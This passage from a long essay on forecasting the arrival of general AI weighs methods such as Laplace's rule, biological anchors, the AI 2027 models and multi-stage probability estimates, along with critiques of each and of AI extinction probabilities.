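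The people who wanted a bigger correction had trouble justifying its size. Kokotajlo asked Erdil why ordinary engineering should take another 30 years after 2030, rather than three or 300. Erdil replied that he was essentially giving the odds he would bet at, based on intuition. His forecast also had a very long tail, with a one in three chance of more than 75 years and a one in five chance of more than 175. When the three discussed delays from regulation and shortages of money, one of them said "there could be a lot of factors I'm missing". A long tail represents that worry better than a multiplier, because it leaves the early dates possible.

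None of the three medians has passed yet. In a later retrospective posted with *AI Timelines*, one participant wrote that AI progress seemed to be reaching real use with a moderate lag rather than a huge one, though the evidence for this was noisy. A reviewer whose dates had been a little earlier than Cotra's had moved about halfway from her view to Kokotajlo's.

### Allowing for a wrong model

A forecaster who has built a careful model can ask what happens if the model is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set out the calculation for disasters that experts consider extremely unlikely, such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. Let X be the event and A the statement that the expert's argument is sound. The expert has calculated only P(X|A), the probability of X if A is true. The probability that anyone needs for a decision is

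P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model gives a 90% chance of general AI by 2035. The forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that the model is sound, and if it isn't, she would put the chance of general AI by 2035 at 30%. Then

P(X) = 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 + 0.12 = 0.66

Her forecast falls from 90% to 66%. Applying the same calculation to each year also changes the median. If the model gives 50% by 2031 and her fallback for that year is 15%, the combined figure is 36%. If the probability then rises evenly to 66% in 2035, it reaches 50% in about 2033, two years later than the model's median.

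Ord and colleagues use a more dramatic example, in which the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion according to a report. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is seriously flawed, and that if it is, the chance of the catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

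The chance that a scientific paper is badly wrong is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical journals, which estimated that between one and ten papers in a thousand would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and some badly wrong papers are never retracted. To estimate the chance that a paper is sound, they suggest multiplying the probabilities that the background theory is adequate, that the model built on it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct.

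For an AI forecast, the theory might be that computing power drives progress, and the model might be a set of growth rates and a threshold. A forecaster who is 75% confident in the theory, 85% confident in the model if the theory holds, and 95% confident in the calculations should be about 61% confident in the whole argument. Confidence in the calculations should be below 100% because people make mistakes surprisingly often, even in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill.

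Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, doubt about an argument could just as well lower a probability as raise it. Doubt raises a tiny probability, such as one in a billion, because almost any estimate we would use if the argument were flawed is higher, and it lowers a very high probability because almost any such estimate is lower. They also say the adjustment hardly matters for ordinary probabilities, but this assumes that flaws are rare. Forecasts of general AI give ordinary probabilities, but their arguments are far more likely to be wrong, so the adjustment can be large, as the table shows for a model that gives 90%.

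| Trust in the model | Fallback 10% | Fallback 30% | Fallback 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 84% | 86% |
| 60% | 58% | 66% | 74% |
| 30% | 34% | 48% | 62% |

The fallback is the hardest number to estimate, because the forecaster has to imagine that her best argument has failed without knowing how. If it failed because computing power matters less than she thought, she might put general AI by 2035 at 15%. If it failed because she ignored how much AI would speed up research, she might say 95%. If she thinks the first failure is three times as likely as the second, her fallback would be 35%. But this covers only the two failures she has thought of. Ord and colleagues point out that no argument can take full account of the chance that it is itself flawed, because that would require another argument, which might also be flawed.

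A second argument helps if it doesn't depend on the first. If two independent arguments each have a 40% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is only 16%. Forecasts of general AI are rarely that independent, because so many assume that computing power will keep growing and that more of it will keep producing better systems.

### Laplace's rule

One way to get a fallback is to ignore how AI works and count the years of failure. In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out how to estimate the chance of an event from its record alone. Applied to general AI, his rule assumes that the chance of success, p, is the same every year, and that before the first attempt every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely.

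For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Averaged over every possible p, this comes to 1 ÷ (n + 1). The average chance of n + m failures in a row is likewise 1 ÷ (n + m + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of m more failures after n failures, which is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). The chance of success within those m years is what remains:

m ÷ (n + m + 1)

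Researchers have been trying to build general AI since the Dartmouth conference in 1956, so n is 70. For the next ten years, the rule gives 10 ÷ 81, or about 12%. The only evidence it uses is the 70 years without success, so it accounts for obstacles nobody has identified yet in the same way as known ones, such as combinatorial explosion and the frame problem.

The rule gives absurd answers for a new field. In 1956, with no failures yet, it would have given a 50% chance of general AI within a year and a 91% chance (10 ÷ 11) within ten years, which is more optimistic than even Simon was.

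Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, fixed this in a 2021 report on what he called semi-informative priors. Instead of treating every p as equally likely, he began with a low chance of success in the first year, which he based partly on how often researchers have achieved other very ambitious goals. If that first-year chance is 1 in 300, close to the value he preferred, the formula becomes

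m ÷ (n + m + 299)

This gives a probability of about 3.2% for the ten years after 1956 and 2.6% for the ten years after 2026. Seventy years of failure now lower the probability only slightly, because someone who already expected a long wait learns little from them.

Davidson also questioned whether a year is the right unit. Far more people work on AI now than in 1960, with far bigger computers, so more gets done in a year. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi informative priors* explains that he measured attempts in three ways: by calendar years, by the work researchers have done, and by the computing power they have used. If attempts are measured by research, and the total amount of research doubles over the next ten years, those years will contain as many attempts as all the years since 1956. Laplace's original rule would then give nearly 50% instead of 12%. Davidson's low starting chance keeps his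 own figures well below that, and his central estimate was 8% by 2036, given that nobody had built general AI by the time he wrote.

In the 2021 essay *AI Timelines* (not the later dialogue of the same title), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, used Davidson's figures to decide how much evidence to require of other forecasts. Davidson's priors gave probabilities of 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, while the more detailed model described below gave about 50% by 2055 and 80% by 2100. Karnofsky concluded that nobody should be too surprised if AI succeeds soon, because its history is short and investment in it is growing fast.

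Such a prior can support little more than that. The formula based on calendar years would give the same answer in 2026 whether the best program could prove new theorems or only play draughts. Laplace saw this problem when he used his rule to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He added that anyone who understands why it rises should be far more confident.

Direct evidence can quickly outweigh the prior. Suppose a forecaster starts with Laplace's 12% (odds of 10 to 71), then sees test results that she considers five times as likely if general AI is less than ten years away as they would be otherwise. Her odds become 50 to 71, or about 41%. Most of her forecast now depends on the factor of five, and she can't use Laplace's rule to check whether that factor is right. The prior is most useful when there is no such evidence, or when a forecaster wants to check how much her evidence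 has changed her forecast.

### The 10% in biological anchors

The simplest way to allow for a missing item is to add a line for it. Cotra did this in her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), usually called the biological anchors report. She wanted to know when somebody could afford the computing power to train transformative AI, which she defined as AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of the time, had taken about 10<sup>23</sup> arithmetic operations to train. She estimated how many operations transformative AI would need by comparing it with several things that biology has done.

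| Hypothesis | What the training would resemble | Typical number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from childhood to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, in three versions | Training a network that runs at the brain's speed | Depends on how long its tasks take | 65% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many settings as the human genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
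| Evolution | All the nervous systems of our ancestors | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |
| None of these | More operations than any hypothesis predicts | Not stated | 10% |

Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that the last 10% covers the possibility that all the hypotheses greatly underestimate the computing power needed. Cotra then estimated how fast spending on AI would rise, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how fast better methods would reduce the computing power needed. *Biological Anchors*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives her results as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

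Cotra's catch-all allowance covers only the possibility that AI needs far more computing power than she thought, not the possibility that the growth rates are wrong. She discussed other omissions qualitatively. Unexpected routes to transformative AI could make it arrive sooner, and missing data or regulation could make it arrive later. She guessed that these roughly balanced, so she left the median unchanged.

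The largest known error in Cotra's forecast was in how fast training methods would improve. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), she expected better methods to make training about 30% more efficient each year, but Epoch AI later estimated the gain at 200%. Because of this and smaller errors, her model and Davidson's later version of it expected effective computing power (the amount available, adjusted for better methods) to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, when it actually grew by a factor of about 10.7. If AI needed a trillion times more effective computing power than was available in 2020, reaching that amount would take nearly 22 years at the expected rate and less than 12 at the actual rate.

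The rate of improvement in methods, one of the main inputs to Cotra's model, was a known unknown. She warned readers, "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the computing power needed to match a 2012 program had halved about every 16 months, a gain of nearly 70% a year. She assumed slower progress, reasoning that researchers could work directly on improving a narrow test but could not yet do that for transformative AI, which might also need progress on several separate problems. These were sensible reasons for caution, but they made the error worse. With the 70% figure, the trillionfold increase would have taken about 18 years instead of 22.

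Changing the listed inputs also moved the forecast much more than the 10% allowance could. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that Cotra's best guess for transformative AI by 2036 was 18%, but her conservative assumptions gave 2% and her aggressive ones gave 45%. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised the model for using single values for inputs such as how fast methods improve. A range of values for each would have given more weight to very early dates.

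It is too early to call the 2052 median wrong. Astral Codex Ten says it no longer seems plausible, and notes that Davidson's version, when corrected with Epoch's growth rates, gives 2030, which matches current opinion. But current opinion is also a forecast, and so far only the growth rates have been tested against what happened.

### Yudkowsky's objection to the anchors

Yudkowsky thought no allowance could fix the report's forecast, because it measured the wrong thing. In his view, the date of general AI depends on both how much hardware exists and how much people know about using it, and the more they know, the less hardware they need. Nobody can graph that knowledge, so he compared calculating the hardware precisely to looking for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. He thought general AI would probably come by a route Cotra hadn't imagined, using computing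 power in a different way.

Yudkowsky also argued that the errors were more likely to be overestimates than underestimates. Knowledge rarely disappears, so the most efficient known way to build something usually comes to need fewer resources over time. An earlier forecaster had calculated that evolution used about 10<sup>43</sup> operations to produce the human brain, and treated this as a middle estimate of what AI would need. Yudkowsky says anyone could have seen that it was too high, even without knowing which better method people would find. Widening the range around such an estimate doesn't correct an error in its midpoint.

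Yudkowsky's last complaint was that the 2020 report's median date, about 2050, fit a joke known as Platt's law, that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. He allowed that a new argument deserves consideration even if similar ones have failed, but he thought the report's argument repeated their mistake.

Cotra had answered part of this in the report. She argued that once developers could afford to build transformative AI by the expensive method she described, somebody would build it that way or more cheaply. Karnofsky therefore described the model as a soft upper limit on the date. His own median was 40 years away, and some people who had used the same report had medians of 15 years or less, so he thought Yudkowsky had made Platt's law sound more exact than it was.

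An upper limit is easier to defend than a median, but most readers didn't take the report that way, and Cotra treated 2050 as a central estimate. The limit also holds only if the compute-intensive method would work. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't, and suspected that systems like GPT-3 would not get much better than GPT-3 itself. That view has held up badly. Astral Codex Ten notes that no new approach has replaced the one Cotra had in mind and that progress has stayed fairly measurable. Yudkowsky's expectation that her dates were too late looks better. He reasoned that either the existing methods would succeed early or people would find others, and so far the existing methods have improved faster than she assumed.

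### The gaps in AI 2027

The forecast published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 expressed its allowances for unlisted factors in months. One of its two models estimated when AI would reach the top human scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks designed by METR. It then added the time needed to go from there to a superhuman coder, an AI system that could do all the programming at an AI company better, faster and more cheaply than the company's best engineers.

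The forecasters divided that extra time among a list of gaps. RE-Bench tasks take hours, while real projects take months. Real code is also longer and more tangled, and nobody supplies a score to show whether the work is going well. An engineer has to handle several connected projects and know the company's own tools, and the AI system has to be fast and cheap enough to be worth using. The last item covered any other gaps in difficulty that the forecasters had not named. Each forecaster gave a range of months for every item, and a computer drew values from the ranges thousands of times to produce a spread of dates. The forecasters also shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up research along the way.

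Suppose a forecaster gives the named gaps 12, 4, 6, 2, 2 and 6 months, and allows 4 months for unnamed gaps. The total is three years, and the unnamed gaps make up a ninth of it. Nothing in the method shows whether a ninth is reasonable. The fault-tree experiments suggest that it may be too low.

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs under the name titotal published a long critique of the forecast. Much of it concerned the way AI's time horizon grew in the models. In some of the runs, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the next takes 4.5 and the one after that about four. The total for any number of doublings, however large, is less than

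5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 50 months

The time horizon therefore becomes infinite within 50 months, wherever it starts. Suppose the target is tasks that take a month of working time, about 167 hours. With steady doublings every five months, an AI system that starts at one hour reaches the target in 37 months, and one that starts a thousand times lower takes 87. With the shrinking doublings, the same two systems take about 27 and 42 months, so the current abilities of AI, which ought to be the best evidence available, hardly affect the answer. titotal argued that the forecasters had given little justification for a curve with such strong consequences, and that the detail of the models made guesses look like findings.

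Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, agreed with some of the criticisms, and the group changed the model in response. But he defended the accelerating curve. He argued that if AI eventually becomes better than people at tasks of any length, its time horizon must become infinite at some date, which can never happen with steady doublings. He also expected that a system able to do a month's work would need few new skills to do two months' work. He thought a rough model with visible assumptions was still better than an unexplained guess.

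Lifland's argument gives a good reason to expect the curve to bend at some point, but not to assume 10% per doubling or a bend that has already begun. An allowance for unnamed gaps could not have corrected a mistake in those assumptions, because time horizons were already on the list. If the doublings stayed steady, the forecast would lengthen by years, and a few extra months under "other" would have made little difference.

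## Do unforeseen factors delay general AI, or only make its date less certain?

General AI will come later than forecast if it needs something nobody has foreseen, and earlier if there is a faster way to build it that nobody has foreseen. If these two kinds of surprise are equally likely, the forecaster mainly has reason to be less certain about the date. People who disagree about the date often disagree about which kind is more common.

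### Requirements and routes

Suppose researchers have to solve three independent problems to build general AI, and they have a 50% chance of solving each one within ten years. Their chance of solving all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Now suppose instead that solving any one of the three is enough. The researchers then fail only if they solve none of them, which has a 12.5% chance, so their chance of success is 87.5%.

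A fourth problem that the forecaster hasn't thought of, with the same odds, lowers the first figure to 6.3% if it is another requirement and raises the second to 93.8% if it is another route.

Real problems are rarely independent, because a better training method or more computing power may help with several of them. In the middle row of the table, one shared cause has a 50% chance of settling all the problems together, and otherwise they are independent.

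| How the problems are related | All three needed | All four needed | Any of three enough | Any of four enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12.5% | 6.3% | 87.5% | 93.8% |
| Linked half the time | 31.3% | 28.1% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| Always linked | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An extra requirement halves the chance of success when the problems are independent, but lowers it by only about three percentage points when they are linked half the time. Such links also make extra routes less helpful.

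A forecaster usually can't tell which kind of factor she has missed. Let L be the chance that researchers solve the problem she has listed by some date, and U the chance that they solve an unlisted one by then, independently of the first. The chance of general AI by that date is

L × U, if both are needed

L + U − L × U, if either is enough

(L + U) ÷ 2, if she thinks these two cases are equally likely

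If the unlisted problem is as hard as the listed one, U equals L and her forecast doesn't change. For example, a 50% chance becomes 25% in the first case and 75% in the second, which average to 50%. But she knows less about the unlisted problem, which might take a month or a century. Averaging L with the more spread-out U moves some of her probability to very early dates and some to very late ones.

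Her forecast moves later overall if she thinks unlisted requirements are more common than unlisted routes. If she thinks they are three times as common, her 50% falls to 37.5%. Her forecast also moves later if she expects unlisted problems to be harder than listed ones.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, treated the problem almost entirely as a list of requirements. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges had put the chance of such AI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. Sanders worked at OpenAI but gave his own views.

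They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that does nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at roughly human cost or less, which they set at $25 an hour. They also required companies to be using it on a large scale by the start of 2043. This is a much higher standard than general AI, and they thought a more expensive or uneven kind of AGI might well arrive sooner.

Each probability in the table assumes that all the steps above it have succeeded.

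| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGI learns faster than people do | 40% | Not needed |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies build cheap, good robots in quantity | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 99% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail it | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% | 95% |
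| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 98% |
| All of them | 0.4% | 41% |

The third step has the lowest probability. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that a human brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> operations a second, and that computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains. They expected hardware to improve at most 100-fold within 15 years, so AI would have to work with roughly a thousandth of the computation they attributed to a brain. They thought this was possible but unlikely.

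Several steps look easier in late 2026. To show how hard it is to make AI reliable, the paper listed about 30 predictions about self-driving cars, most of which had already failed. It also expressed doubt that AI drivers would match people in cost and quality even by 2043. Waymo's safety record on city streets has since weakened that argument, though its service is still expensive to run. AI has also advanced much further in mathematics and programming than most forecasters expected. Customers now pay AI companies enough to finance far more chip production than in 2023. Robots have improved less, and nobody knows what it would cost for AI to do nearly every job.

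If we raise the probabilities of the first three steps to 95%, 80% and 50%, raise that of chip production to 80%, and leave the rest unchanged, the result is about 7%. That is 17 times the original figure but still below the judges' range.

The definition of general AI affects the estimate more than these changes do. If general AI only has to do most intellectual work, at any cost and in a single laboratory, the steps about running costs, robots and mass production no longer apply. The original probabilities for the other seven steps multiply to 9%.

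Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that multiplying ten probabilities would almost inevitably give a low answer, and asked whether their framework was a trick. They argued that it wasn't, because their steps were general enough to cover many ways of building AGI. They had also estimated the probability of each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had succeeded. For example, they assumed that people would build chip factories much faster in a world close to AGI. They offered their 41% estimate for 2100 as evidence that the method can produce a high number.

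That figure shows that the method allows for optimism about a distant date, but not that the ten steps for 2043 are the right ones. An appendix to the paper gives a reason to doubt that they are. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described 20 futures without transformative AGI and two with it, which might suggest a starting guess of 9% that it arrives. They admitted that somebody who listed two futures without it and 20 with it could start from 91%.

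### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky had criticised this way of forecasting years earlier. *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts his example, the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate of Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, so at most about 2% overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures would have left him a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

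Trump's victory doesn't prove that 2% was too low in 2015, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The estimates for the later stages are more clearly mistaken. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked, so his chance at the fifth should be higher than it seemed at the start.

Yudkowsky identified three problems with estimating an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. Forecasters don't adjust the probabilities of later stages enough for success in the earlier ones. They also overlook alternative routes, so some of the stages may not be necessary. Finally, people prefer moderate probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. Ten stages at 90% each give 35% overall, and reaching 80% would take nearly 98% for each stage. Someone who has learned to distrust high confidence may hesitate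 to say 98% even when it is right. Yudkowsky called the method "a doomed methodology" and advised people never to use it.

The blogger jefftk (2016), one of his targets, defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He had listed things that could go wrong with cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later, and multiplied together the chances of avoiding each one. He said that he had used conditional probabilities and could see only one realistic route to revival. He agreed that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages succeeding and then adjust the later probabilities fully. An early version of his list also had so many entries for "other" reasons that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. A catch-all allowance can therefore be too big as well as too small, especially if the forecaster adds one at every stage.

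jefftk still thought the method useful, because it makes people think through the steps and so helps them avoid the planning fallacy. He noted that businesses use it to predict how many visitors to a website will end up buying something, and that it works fairly well. But those businesses can usually measure what share of visitors gets past each step, and nobody has such figures for general AI.

TFD observes in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* that arguments from alternative routes can go wrong in the opposite direction. Suppose someone lists ten possible routes to general AI and gives each a modest-looking 10% chance of working. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 65%. If each route's true chance is 1%, that chance should be less than 10%.

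### Obstacles that slow progress without stopping it

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI safety, argued in an online discussion that the ten steps were "unnecessarily conjunctive", meaning that the calculation required too many separate successes. A war over Taiwan, for example, would make AGI harder to build but not impossible. He thought the forecasters should add up the effects of such setbacks instead of multiplying the chances of avoiding them.

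Suppose a student must average at least 50% over five exams and has an even chance of reaching 50% in each. If she needed 50% in every exam, her chance of passing would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. But a good result in one exam can make up for a bad one in another, so her actual chance is about 50%. Similarly, very efficient software could make up for expensive chips, and capable AI could make up for clumsy robots.

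Sanders answered that the last five steps covered only setbacks that would keep transformative AGI from arriving in time in a world otherwise on course for it, so a war or recession too mild to do that would not count. He accepted part of another criticism, that Taiwan would matter less in a world that had massively increased its chip production. He said he and Allyn-Feuer might have relied too much on where factories make chips today.

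Christiano also used driverless cars to challenge the estimate of the brain's computing power. If driving takes a tenth of the brain, and AI needs anywhere near as much computation as the paper's middle estimate, the computers in existing cars should be far too weak to drive. He therefore didn't see how the slow progress of driverless cars could be evidence that AGI was missing anything besides computing power. Christiano had himself been too optimistic about these cars. In 2017 his median forecast was that people would be able to hail one in 10 to 20 American cities by mid-2023, when the number was at most one.

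Another commenter pointed out that the list contained five events that could delay transformative AGI and none that could speed it up, and suggested three of the second kind: an international race to build AGI, a scientific breakthrough by an expensive early AGI, and an investment boom. If each has a 5% chance of producing transformative AGI by 2043 in a world that would otherwise miss the date, the total probability rises from 0.4% to about 14%. At 1% each, it rises to about 3%. Sanders agreed that including them gives "much higher numbers" and said it was "very reasonable to do so".

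The commenter's 5% figures are also guesses, and may be too high. An investment boom is unlikely to make up for being decades behind schedule, whereas a small delay is enough to miss a deadline that would only just have been met. But adding even 1% for each of the three omitted routes makes the forecast about eight times as high, so the original 0.4% depended heavily on there being almost no such routes.

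### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves gave a reason to expect unlisted requirements to keep appearing. Their 2011 article *The Singularity Isn't Near* replied to Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that technology would be changing at an overwhelming pace by 2045. Allen and Greaves accepted that computers might keep getting faster, but thought human-level AI also needed the right software, which nobody could write without a deep scientific understanding of human thought.

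Allen and Greaves expected that understanding to come slowly. When scientists look more closely at a natural system, they usually find more detail, and then need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to explain it. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. It suggests that a forecaster's list of obstacles tends to grow, because solving one problem reveals others.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the example of OpenWorm, a project to simulate a tiny worm with only 302 nerve cells. Biologists had already mapped all of the cells' connections, and the project's leaders expected to succeed by 2014, or by 2020 at the latest. In 2023 the simulated worm still couldn't crawl or eat.

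Kurzweil's reply to Allen, *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*, argues that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen feared, because the human genome contains only about 50 million bytes of information once repetition is removed. The brain must therefore consist largely of repeated patterns. Kurzweil also argued that software improves quickly. In one example, a planning problem that would have taken a computer 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, a speed-up of 43 million times. Faster computers accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

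The argument from the genome is weak. A short set of instructions can be very hard to work out from the thing it builds, and the worm's entire genome would fit in about 25 million bytes. The planning example is better evidence, but it is one well-defined mathematical problem, and progress may be faster on such problems than on those nobody can yet state precisely.

Neither man foresaw how AI would develop, and both expected people to learn a great deal from the brain first. The complexity brake may have slowed brain science as much as Allen expected, but the developers of language models mostly avoided it by training large networks on text. If general AI needs something that training can't supply, it may still require a scientific theory of thought.

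### The hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman thought unforeseen difficulties often bring unforeseen solutions. In 1967 he described a paper mill at Karnaphuli, in what is now Bangladesh, whose planners meant to use local bamboo. Soon after the mill opened, the bamboo flowered and died, which happens only once in several decades. The managers found bamboo in other parts of the country, arranged to ship it by river, and began looking for faster-growing plants. The mill ended up with a more varied supply than its planners had intended.

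Hirschman reasoned that people underestimate their own creativity, because nobody can count on an idea before having it. They therefore attempt a difficult project only if they also underestimate its difficulties by about as much. He called this the principle of the hiding hand, as if a hand were helpfully hiding the difficulties. If the two errors are equal, unforeseen obstacles and unforeseen solutions should roughly cancel out, and the forecast should be about right.

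In 2016 Bent Flyvbjerg tested the principle on 2,062 projects, such as dams, railways and tunnels. He reasoned that if Hirschman was right, when a project cost more than expected, its benefits should usually exceed expectations by even more. He and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reported that this pattern held for only about 22% of projects. In the other 78%, ignorance of the difficulties had led people into projects that turned out worse than planned.

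Lavagnon Ika, who studies project management, objected that Flyvbjerg had tested a straw man. Hirschman was interested in how people solve problems during a project, and comparing costs and benefits with the first estimates doesn't measure that. Suppose a dam costs 30% more than planned and supplies 10% less water, but would have supplied none if its engineers hadn't found a way to seal a cracked foundation. This dam would count against Hirschman in Flyvbjerg's test, although its engineers did what Hirschman described.

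Ika's objection defends the idea that people find unexpected solutions, but it doesn't help anyone make an accurate forecast. In Flyvbjerg's data, such solutions usually weren't enough to make a project as good as its planners had promised. Hirschman had much less evidence than Flyvbjerg. He drew on only eleven projects, all financed by the World Bank, and one of them, the mill at Karnaphuli, is memorable because its managers succeeded.

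### Why bridges run late and solar panels don't

In the comments on the 2023 dialogue *AI Timelines*, davidconrad wrote that when he worked on civil engineering projects and on bringing consumer products to market, the surprises were mostly obstacles. But in solar panels and computer chips, surprises seemed to him to have balanced out or even sped up progress. He asked why fields differ in this way.

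The reply was that the difference lay in how people forecast, and that what he had seen in construction was the planning fallacy. Unknown unknowns were a separate matter, and should lead forecasters to give more probability to both earlier and later dates.

That is probably part of the answer, since a trend in solar prices, unlike a construction plan, already reflects decades of surprises. But the RAND study of pioneer plants suggests that the work itself also matters, because most discoveries add to a design, however careful the forecast.

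The two kinds of work also differ in whether every part has to succeed. A bridge needs foundations, towers, cables and a road, and a serious problem with any of them delays the whole bridge. The price of solar cells depends on whichever method works best. If ten companies try ten ways of making cheaper cells and nine of them fail, the price can still fall because of the tenth, and the failed methods don't appear on the price graph.

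Many AI laboratories try many methods, and only one has to work to set a record score on a benchmark, just as only one has to work to lower the price of solar cells. This may partly explain why test scores have risen faster than forecast. But a general AI has to do most kinds of intellectual work, so one lasting weakness could delay it even while record scores keep rising. If the definition also includes physical work, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's did, general AI needs robots too, and surprises are more likely to delay it.

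The history of AI also shows how strongly the requirements can be linked. In 1970 a forecaster might have listed translation, handwriting and everyday conversation as three separate problems, guessed a probability of solving each and multiplied them. That would have greatly understated the chance of solving all three, because researchers eventually did so with the same method, training large neural networks on examples. But the method took decades to arrive, and all three problems stayed unsolved until then. If the requirements for general AI are linked in this way, it is less likely to be held up by one last unsolved problem, but we still can't tell from this how soon a shared solution will come.

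### What would automated research change?

Christiano and Sanders both thought the main disagreement was about how much AI would speed up its own development. If AI can do research, it could help with most of the items on the list at once, as well as items nobody has listed yet.

Suppose researchers have to solve three remaining problems in order, and each would take ten years at today's pace. General AI is then 30 years away. If solving the first problem automates enough research to double the pace, the other two take five years each and the total falls to 20. A fourth, unforeseen problem would add five years instead of ten. But if solving it requires building a new kind of factory or watching robots work in thousands of homes for years, faster research may barely help, and the problem would still add nearly ten years.

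Allyn-Feuer and Sanders doubted that AI short of their standard would speed up progress much. They argued that earlier technologies had also helped to improve themselves without causing explosive growth. Steam engines made it cheaper to mine the coal they burned, yet British economic growth per person never exceeded 1% a year in the 1700s. They also thought a lack of money held back research more than a shortage of clever people did, since millions of clever people work on other things. An AI researcher that cost as much as a human one would therefore change little.

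They accepted that much cheaper AI researchers could speed up research enormously, but said that transformative AGI would already have arrived by then. This argument leaves out systems that are cheap and good at research but can't do most other jobs. METR's estimate of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that such systems may matter, though AI is probably not the only cause of the speedup.

Computer chips are the hardest of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's examples to interpret. Engineers have used computers to design better chips for decades, and the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, with no visible jump when design software arrived. They take this as a sign that the software didn't speed up progress much. But chips were also becoming far more complicated, and without the software the doubling might have slowed or stopped. If AI research is getting harder in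 the same way, automation could be doing much of the research while the rate of progress stays the same.

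## Are probabilities for the arrival of general AI worth giving?

A probability for the arrival of general AI is worth giving when it helps someone decide what to do or lets others find mistakes in the reasoning. It is a poor measurement because nobody has yet shown that they can forecast this event well. Two prominent critics of AI probabilities mainly attacked estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, and only part of their argument applies to arrival dates.

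### The argument against probabilities of extinction

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on these probabilities. They don't object to estimating them as an academic exercise. But they think a government must give people a reason when it restricts what they may do, and that a number the forecaster can't explain doesn't justify a restriction.

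Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways to justify a probability. One is to count past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. Forecasters of extinction have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. Another is to calculate from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids, because thousands of small impacts show how quickly impacts become rarer as their size increases, and data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress.

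The last way is to trust the judgment of someone with a good record. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

Forecasters' records on other questions can't show which of them is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would exaggerate a one-in-a-million danger ten thousandfold. If the two answered different questions, they would need about a hundred million answers under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, before the more accurate one was 95% likely to have the better score.

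Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects them differently. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with less than a 1% chance. Even 1,000 is more than anyone is likely to answer about rare disasters.

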